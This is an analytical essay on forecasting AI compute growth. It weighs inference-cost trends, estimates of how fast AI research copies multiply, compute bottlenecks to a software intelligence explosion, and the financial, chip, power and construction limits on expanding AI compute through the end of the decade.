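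In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that harder tasks often require more steps and that inference can be expensive at first. But he replies that the cost of a given capability then falls quickly, as smaller models learn to do the same work and models learn to reason in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

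Denain estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the slower rate, it would cost $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its chart, and the chart has few data points from which to estimate a slope. In another study, a better method of reinforcement learning more than doubled the improvement from a given increase in compute, although on much smaller models. OpenAI also had little reason to make this training efficient when it was only a small part of the total.

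Ord and Denain can both be right about cost, because Ord is mainly concerned with the newest capabilities and Denain with ones that models already have. Suppose the best model costs $100 per task today, the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 5-fold a year, and the cost of using the best model rises 3-fold a year. In two years, today's level would cost $4 per task and the new best model would cost $900. A company whose work stayed the same would save money, while one that always needed the best model would pay nine times as much per task.

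Ord's concern would be more serious if the cost of a given level of performance stopped falling so fast. Denain thinks it might, because a model below a certain size may never work well as a general agent, however well a developer distils it. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, so costs may already be falling more slowly than benchmarks suggest for the tasks that companies want agents to do.

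## What happens when compute and algorithms are multiplied

If a developer triples its compute and needs a third as much computation per copy, it can run nine times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply this multiplication to all the world's AI systems. They estimate that the number of AI systems doing research could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. They conclude from this that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

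### The argument for 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the compute that companies use to run models, which they take to grow 2.5-fold a year. They round this up from the 2.3-fold yearly growth in Nvidia's installed computing power, partly because AI companies' revenue was at least doubling each year and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before.

They then estimate that models of a given ability become ten times as efficient to run each year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a cloud company was selling Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a higher MMLU score, for about 4 cents per million, a 500-fold drop in price.

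If companies used all the added compute to run more copies and kept the models' ability the same, the number of copies would grow by a factor of

10 × 2.5 = 25 a year.

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, and this still determines how fast total research effort grows because people do most of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to change once AI systems contribute as much as people do. Suppose there are 10 million human researchers, and AI systems do the work of another 10 million. A year later, the AI systems would do the work of 250 million, and total research effort would have grown 13-fold. A year before they matched human researchers, they would have done the work of only 400,000.

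A parallel calculation covers training. The compute in the largest runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms made training about three times as efficient. Improvements after pretraining, such as better prompting and tool use, added another factor of three. The product is

4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40,

which MacAskill and Moorhouse give as "more than 30x" a year. This number describes how fast the best models improve. They also suggest that the gains after pretraining could raise the growth of the AI population from 25 to 75 times a year.

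The factor of three for those gains is an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it, as Ho points out in his survey for Epoch AI. Multiplying 25 by three to get 75 is also hard to justify, because Llama 3.1 8B's benchmark score already reflects its post-training, so the tenfold gain in efficiency includes some of the same improvements.

### How large a slowdown the argument survives

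MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that total research effort would still grow far faster than it does now if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. This is true only if slowing progress means dividing the yearly percentage increase by 100. An AI population that grows 25-fold a year increases by 2,400 percent, and a hundredth of that is 24 percent, still six times the growth rate of human research effort. But the same population doubles every 2.6 months. If each doubling took 100 times as long, or more than 21 years, the population would grow by 3.3 percent a year, more slowly than human research effort.

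The choice of measure also affects the claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human effort. That figure is AI effort's growth rate of 2,400 percent divided by human effort's growth rate of 4 percent. Measured by doubling times, AI effort is growing about 80 times as fast.

A century of progress in a decade requires technology to advance ten times as fast as usual. In the paper's economic model, the speed of progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.75, because people who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. A tenfold speed-up therefore takes 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, so effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year to keep up the pace. After ten years, it has to be

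21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620 times

its original level, which takes roughly one doubling a year. Growth of 25 times a year is 4.6 doublings, so the conclusion survives a slowdown by a factor of about 4.6.

Forethought's short summary, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the more modest claim that the conclusion still holds if improvements slow to half their rate. With half as many doublings, growth of 25 times a year becomes 5 times a year, or about 10 million times over a decade. In the paper's model, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

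### Counting cheaper hardware twice

The tenfold efficiency gain is the least reliable number in the multiplication because it comes from prices, which also fall when chips improve. If chips provide twice as much computing power per dollar, while companies spend the same amount on them and the models don't change, the price of a token halves and companies can buy twice as much computing power. Multiplying the two gains gives four times as many copies, but the new chips can run only twice as many.

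Lower profit margins cause a similar error, since cutting prices doesn't give a company more capacity. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson mention both problems in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), although they think better software caused most of the fall in prices. Efficiency doubled about every four months judging by prices, and about every eight judging by the research on training. They settled on a doubling time of six months, or a fourfold gain each year.

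The models in the price comparison allow a more direct check. MacAskill and Moorhouse list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, the compute needed per token fell 22-fold. Over the 28 months to March 2025, this is a gain of 3.8 times a year. Llama was already on sale by September 2024, and if the period ends there, the gain is 5.4 times a year.

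The other factor of 23 in the price must come from cheaper chips, lower margins and better use of the chips. At the paper's rate of 1.35 a year, cheaper chips account for a factor of about 2. Better use of the chips, such as larger batches or lower precision, lets the same hardware run more copies. Some of the remaining gain therefore belongs in the product, but it is impossible to work out how much from the prices alone.

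MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical reason for the tenfold figure. They assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability, and they estimate that effective training compute grows tenfold a year. One study of a simple board game supports this rule. But in a footnote they derive a weaker rule for language models from the Chinchilla results, in which halving the compute needed to run a model takes four times the effective training compute. Under that rule, tenfold growth makes models only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as efficient to run each year, and the AI population grows about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

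The table compares these estimates with those from the previous section. All rows except the first two use the 2.6-fold growth in total AI compute in the year to mid-2026.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute growth per year | Growth in copies per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 16,000-fold |
| The same, without cheaper hardware | 7.4 | 2.5 | 19 | 6,300-fold |
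| Open-model prices, without cheaper hardware | 3 | 2.6 | 8 | 470-fold |
| Eth and Davidson | 4 | 2.6 | 10 | 1,100-fold |
| Epoch AI's 13-fold price fall, without cheaper hardware | 8.7 | 2.6 | 23 | 12,000-fold |

The figure in the last row is probably too high because it still includes changes in profit margins. Without the hardware correction, it would be 34 times a year. The estimate of about 8 times a year is better supported because margins affect the prices of open models less. Even that could be too high for typical use, since Zhu's estimate that prices across the whole market fall 2.1-fold a year implies growth of less than 4 times a year after correcting for cheaper hardware.

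For agents with long contexts, Li's estimate that hardware capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year is a better measure than the 2.6-fold growth in FLOP/s. Multiplying it by a threefold gain in efficiency gives growth of about 14 times a year, if better models save as much memory as arithmetic. A forecast that starts from token prices needs a further correction before it can use the 4.6-fold figure, because the memory improvements that raised capacity also made tokens cheaper and are therefore already included in the price trend.

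Whether growth is 8-fold or 25-fold a year matters less than the last column of the table suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. These would equal the world's 10 million human researchers in 17 months at 25-fold yearly growth, and in about 27 months at 8-fold.

### More copies or better models

All these products apply to a fixed level of ability. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers spend all the growth in inference compute on more efficient models of the same ability. If a developer always runs its newest model instead, the number of copies grows only about 1.2-fold a year at recent growth rates, because the developer uses better training methods to make the model more capable rather than smaller.

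Suppose a developer can run 100,000 copies of its model today. After two years at these rates, it could use its chips to run either about 6 million copies of a model as capable as today's or 135,000 copies of its newest model.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that developers will choose whichever is more useful, so counting copies of a fixed model understates the growth in research effort. A more capable researcher can be worth many ordinary ones. Their example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves that strong players had suggested.

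The reply works once models can do most research. Before then, a developer may have to move to larger models to make progress, even though it can run far fewer copies of them.

### How algorithmic progress depends on compute

Multiplying the two growth rates gives the right total for a past year whether or not one caused the other. A forecast also requires knowing how algorithmic progress would change if compute growth slowed.

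Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas are useful only once models are large enough. Ho thinks training on human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms. The AI time horizons measured by METR and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this implies that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute takes twice as long to double, time horizons do too.

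The same dependence would also affect the number of copies. If compute growth slowed from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year, compute would double half as often. The number of copies would then grow 4.8-fold a year if efficiency kept improving threefold, but only 2.8-fold if efficiency also doubled half as often, improving 1.7-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues had little direct evidence of what happens in a compute slowdown, because compute kept growing during the years they studied. They offer some experimental support but call it limited. Their model also assumes that software can't keep accelerating without more compute, so it can't be used to test whether that is possible.

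*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, gives evidence against a close connection between algorithmic progress and compute growth. Time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025, although companies were not increasing their spending on compute any faster than before. The post credits new methods such as reinforcement learning, which used only a fraction of total training compute. Algorithmic progress can therefore speed up without faster growth in compute, but it might still slow if compute growth slowed, since developers had several times more compute each year to find and test the new methods.

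### AI's own contribution to the research

The number of copies can also affect algorithmic progress, because developers now use AI to do part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence of this effect. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined results from released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

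METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

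Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. The public measurements still support a substantial speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate from Anthropic's internal capability index rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times after METR added the most recent unreleased models.

"Twice as fast" means twice as many doublings per year. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, twice the pace is 81-fold, not 18-fold. This is easy to misunderstand. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as faster growth in effective compute, but still found signs that some forecasters had interpreted it differently.

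#### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Researchers improve algorithms, which are only one part of effective compute. If training compute grows c-fold a year and algorithms normally improve a-fold, doubling the overall pace without faster compute growth requires algorithms to improve

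2 + log c / log a

times as fast. With c and a both equal to 3, the answer is 3, because the yearly gain from algorithms has to rise from 3-fold to 27-fold. If algorithms normally improve 9-fold a year, the answer is 2.5.

Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. She estimates that algorithmic progress must be 2 to 3 times as fast, a range that reflects uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. This requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, or perhaps 10 times, because ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to that figure, though people may misjudge their own productivity.

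This calculation leaves out growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

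If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the speed-up. If research compute stayed the same, labour would have to grow 3.5-fold to double progress. Tadepalli estimates that counting the growth in research compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

METR and Tadepalli consider different kinds of compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company can also speed up its research by running more experiments. Anthropic's rapidly growing compute spending makes this likely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Several years of such figures would make it easier to separate the two effects.

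Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute growth. More compute allows more experiments and more copies to help with the research, so faster compute growth would probably speed up algorithmic progress too, and slower growth would probably slow it. METR's result doesn't directly change the threefold estimate for inference efficiency, because METR measured how fast the best models improved, not the cost of running a model of fixed ability.

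### From more copies to more research

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Research is different because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

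MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for some duplication. In their model, 100 times the research effort speeds up progress only about 32-fold (100^0.75). But each doubling of effort raises the speed by 68 percent, however large the effort already is. Trammell considers this implausible at very large numbers of researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

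Trammell therefore modifies the usual model by capping useful research effort at the amount that current methods can coordinate. These methods, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, include simulators that let engineers test many factory changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

Suppose a developer can at first coordinate ten times as many copies as it has. If the number of copies grows 8-fold a year and the number it can coordinate grows 3-fold, the developer will have as many copies as it can coordinate after about 28 months. From then on, useful research effort grows 3-fold a year, although the number of copies keeps growing 8-fold.

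What this does to the feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, depends on how fast coordination improves:

- If it keeps pace with research effort, the limit never matters and the usual model is correct.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth won't keep accelerating.

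The limit could matter in AI research for at least two reasons. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

A new copy of an AI system can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together.

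Forecasts need an estimate of how much progress increases with the number of copies, but the argument doesn't provide one. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until someone does this on a large scale, an 8-fold increase in copies could produce anything from almost no extra progress to nearly five times as much progress (8^0.75 ≈ 4.8).

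### Research with limited compute

Even perfectly coordinated researchers may run out of compute for experiments. This is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. Economists describe such limits with a constant-elasticity model:

Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is the labour of people and AI systems, each set to 1 at today's level. The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the term with L shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the speed approaches a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 2^5 = 32 times today's speed, no matter how many researchers there are or how intelligent they are.

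| Labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no maximum |

Epoch AI used ρ = −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would end before AI software became ten times as efficient. Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from other industries are a poor guide. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero, probably because companies reorganise their work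 around whatever they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that efficiency doesn't let researchers run more of these. Davidson responds that training runs have grown faster than the world's compute for a decade, so researchers have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

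That response is weaker because algorithmic progress itself depends on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain they measured came from designs that save more compute at larger scales. If this is right, the growth in training runs may have hidden a shortage of large experiments. Ho points out that existing models of an intelligence explosion leave out this effect and so probably overestimate how much progress comes from research effort. Developers might avoid the problem by improving their data, which may not require larger runs.

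Davidson estimates that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because a maximum speed-up below 10 seems implausible and even one below 30 seems unlikely. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. The estimate is a judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and no one has measured ρ for AI research. Davidson says the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown more than about 1,000-fold. The table suggests it matters somewhat earlier, since with 1,000 times the labour, the speed-up is already three times as large at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

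Anthropic's experience doesn't yet show which value in the table is right. If its researchers have become about ten times as productive, the values imply that research would go between 2.4 and 3.2 times as fast with compute fixed. Those speeds are too close together to tell the values apart, especially because Anthropic's research compute also grew. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

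Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 percent. Ho expects compute to be a strong limit but still gives a similar increase in software efficiency a chance of about 15 percent, which is within Davidson's range.

In practice, compute would grow too. The maximum research speed in the constant-elasticity model is proportional to compute, so it would rise about 2.6-fold a year at the current growth rate. A developer with as much AI labour as it could use would therefore speed up its research by about that much each year, rather than 8- or 23-fold. That is still more than the yearly doubling MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario requires, although research outside AI would also have to wait for laboratory equipment and human drug trials. But their scenario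 covers ten years, and 2.6-fold yearly growth for that long would require about 14,000 times as much compute.

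## How long compute can keep tripling

The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year because buyers have raised their spending about 70 percent a year and each dollar has bought roughly 49 percent more computing power each year. Continued growth requires money, chip factories, and data centers with enough electricity. All of these are already in short supply somewhere, but so far the shortages have delayed projects rather than stopped growth.

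### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their guidance for the full year to $720–740 billion and thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Josh You estimated for Epoch AI in May that AI capital spending by all companies would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. If spending then grew 70 percent a year for four more years, it would reach $8.4 trillion a year, or 7 to 8 percent of current world output.

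A cloud company can pay for capital spending, such as chips and buildings, out of its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before any investment. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70 percent a year since the release of GPT-4, while operating cash flow had grown only 23 percent. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

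The four largest cloud companies had a combined free cash flow of minus $25 billion in that quarter, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal. Only Microsoft still generated enough cash to cover its spending. Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year earlier than its trend implied. Google's parent, Alphabet, also had negative free cash flow, which its trend had not implied until early 2027. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Alphabet's shortfall at $9.1 billion, but the company attributed part of this to a European fine and to the cost of building up stocks of TPUs for sale.

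All of these companies remain profitable despite negative free cash flow, because they pay for equipment at once but deduct its cost from profits over several years. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But further growth now depends more on outside investors, who have become less patient. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it announced higher revenue than analysts had expected and raised the lower end of its spending plans (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

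Much of the outside money is debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that large cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects AI businesses to need still more financing in 2027. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, these commitments could become harder to meet.

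The best evidence that money won't run out soon comes from a much smaller borrower. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors then agreed to provide. Most of it works as follows:

- A company that exists only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion and buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.
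- Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments repay the lenders.
- If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without its support. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google promised to cover some of the rent if the tenant defaults. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers.

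This is also the kind of financing that worries the Bank. Broadcom profits from the chips and guarantees the loans that pay for them, so if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would both lose a customer and owe money to that customer's lenders. Broadcom and its partners want to make the arrangement much larger, supporting more than 20 gigawatts of such systems through 2028, which would cost up to $690 billion at the price of the first deal. In an analysis that Epoch AI summarised in June, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the supply of tokens was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about 10-fold. Lenders have shown that they will finance a fast-growing developer while demand is strong, but nobody has yet seen how they respond when demand falls short of expectations.

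### Chips

In an AI chip, advanced packaging joins logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic dies.

AI chip designers can get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices. They have hardly anyone left to outbid for packaging and memory, so the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as manufacturers add production lines. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which does most of this packaging, could process about 14,500 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. These are midpoints of analysts' ranges. Capacity therefore grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and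 1.87-fold in 2025. AI 2027 assumed that chips of a given area do 1.35 times as much calculation each year. Combining the two for 2025 gives

1.87 × 1.35 ≈ 2.5,

the same as the recent growth in chip sales. The exact match is partly luck, but it shows that packaging has to nearly double every year to sustain the current rate. In 2024 TSMC was planning to add 60 percent a year through 2026, which would support growth of about 2.2 times a year.

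Memory has grown at a similar pace. The market for high-bandwidth memory rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Manufacturers achieved some of the earlier growth by converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, and this gets harder as fewer of those lines remain.

Logic dies could become the next constraint. AI 2027 put AI chips at no more than 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. If the share reached 12 percent in 2025, it doubled each year, and three more doublings would take it to 96 percent in 2028. The 2023 and 2025 estimates don't cover exactly the same production, so this date is rough. If the share instead grows more slowly from 12 percent, with AI chips needing 1.85 times as many wafers each year while total output grows 15 percent, AI chips would use all the advanced logic by about the end of 2029.

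After that, compute would depend on new factories. AI 2027 projected that a wafer shortage would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips also became 1.35 times as good each year, compute sales would grow only 1.7-fold a year. A completely new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, so companies would have to start building now to relieve a shortage in 2030 or 2031.

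### Power and construction

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so capacity per watt has grown about 1.43-fold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of chips used for training had grown more slowly, at 1.28-fold a year since 2010.

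At those rates of improvement, the power that AI uses must grow between 1.75- and 1.95-fold a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold. A reasonable estimate of the power drawn by the chips sold by the end of 2025 is 20 gigawatts, based on 20 million H100e at about a kilowatt each. Five years at that rate would bring the total to between 330 and 560 gigawatts. US power stations together produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

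Official projections are far lower. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's November forecast, which assumes that governments follow their stated policies. The world's data centres double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and AI facilities account for three quarters of the increase. That is about 375 terawatt-hours, or an average of 43 gigawatts. Added to today's 20, it would let AI's power use grow about 1.26-fold a year. Better chips would raise this to

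1.26 × 1.28 ≈ 1.6 to 1.26 × 1.43 ≈ 1.8

for compute. The true figure could be a little higher, because chips don't draw their full power all the time.

The agency cites delays in connecting sites to the grid and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. A new transmission line takes about ten years. Epoch AI found in 2024 that new power plants in the United States had recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Microsoft has already cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

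Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating their own power. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build. Epoch AI calculated that a gas plant with carbon capture, including its running costs, would add at most about 20 percent to the cost of an H100, and about 40 percent by 2030 as each dollar buys more computing power. A company that can afford the chips can therefore afford the electricity. Getting turbines, pipelines and permits in time is harder. The United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year in the 2000s, and AI would need several times that much by the end of this decade at the current growth rate.

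A developer can also spread one training run across several power grids. Epoch AI considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where exchanging results after each training step would take at least 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million steps, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP if each step used a very large batch of text. Distance therefore limits training runs much less than power does, provided developers install enough fibre to carry the data.

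### Longer lead times

Large projects take longer to build than small ones, and investors may want to see results before they pay for the next expansion. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these delays would slow compute growth before any physical limit did. It estimated how long a developer has to wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| Compute investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
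|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Epoch AI assumed this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times included, Epoch AI forecasts 2035 instead, because the delays accumulate with each expansion. Average growth would then be about 1.5-fold a year.

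Companies have so far moved faster than the argument implies. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days, and investors lent against revenue that Anthropic mostly hadn't earned yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Google is also committing to purchases before it sees how each expansion performs, with $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

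These examples weaken the claim that investors must wait for results, but not the estimates of how long construction takes. The longest lead times apply to investments of around $300 billion by a single developer, several times more than OpenAI spends in a year. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large as its central estimate. It also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after a slowdown began, because developers could devote a larger share of their chips to training.

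### When the leading developers run out of room to expand

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world total only by using a larger share of it. You's illustration begins with the two companies together holding 20 percent of the world's compute, slightly above the share they had at the end of 2025. If their compute grows 4-fold a year and the total grows 3-fold, their share after t years is

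20% × (4/3)^t.

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five years. Growth in the world total has since slowed, which brings the date forward.

| Growth of the top two | Growth of the world total | Share after 3 years | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 4.8 years |
| 4 | 2.5 | 82% | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 2.5 | 35% | 7.6 years |

OpenAI's plans are close to the top row at first. In third-party forecasts (cited in You), each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean about another fourfold increase in computing power. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with 3-fold before.

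The two companies would probably struggle to expand their share well before it reached 80 percent, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. If all five leading developers try to grow 4-fold a year, they would reach the limit sooner, because together they already held about 38 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025. With the world total growing 3-fold a year, they would need all of it after 3.4 years.

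Once the leaders have no more share to gain, their compute can grow 4-fold only if the world total does. Chip sales would have to grow 4-fold too, and with price-performance rising 49 percent a year, spending would have to grow

4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year.

Even if price-performance doubled every year, as it did during the switch to Blackwell, spending would also have to double. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 2.7 times a year, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of today's world output. You considers this feasible only if AI first makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise, growth in the leading developers' compute will slow to the pace of the whole industry.

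This argument is stronger than a forecast that spending will collapse, because it holds even if the industry continues on its present path. But it doesn't imply that growth will halt, as You also points out. A developer with a constant share of a growing total still gets more compute every year.

### If spending stops growing

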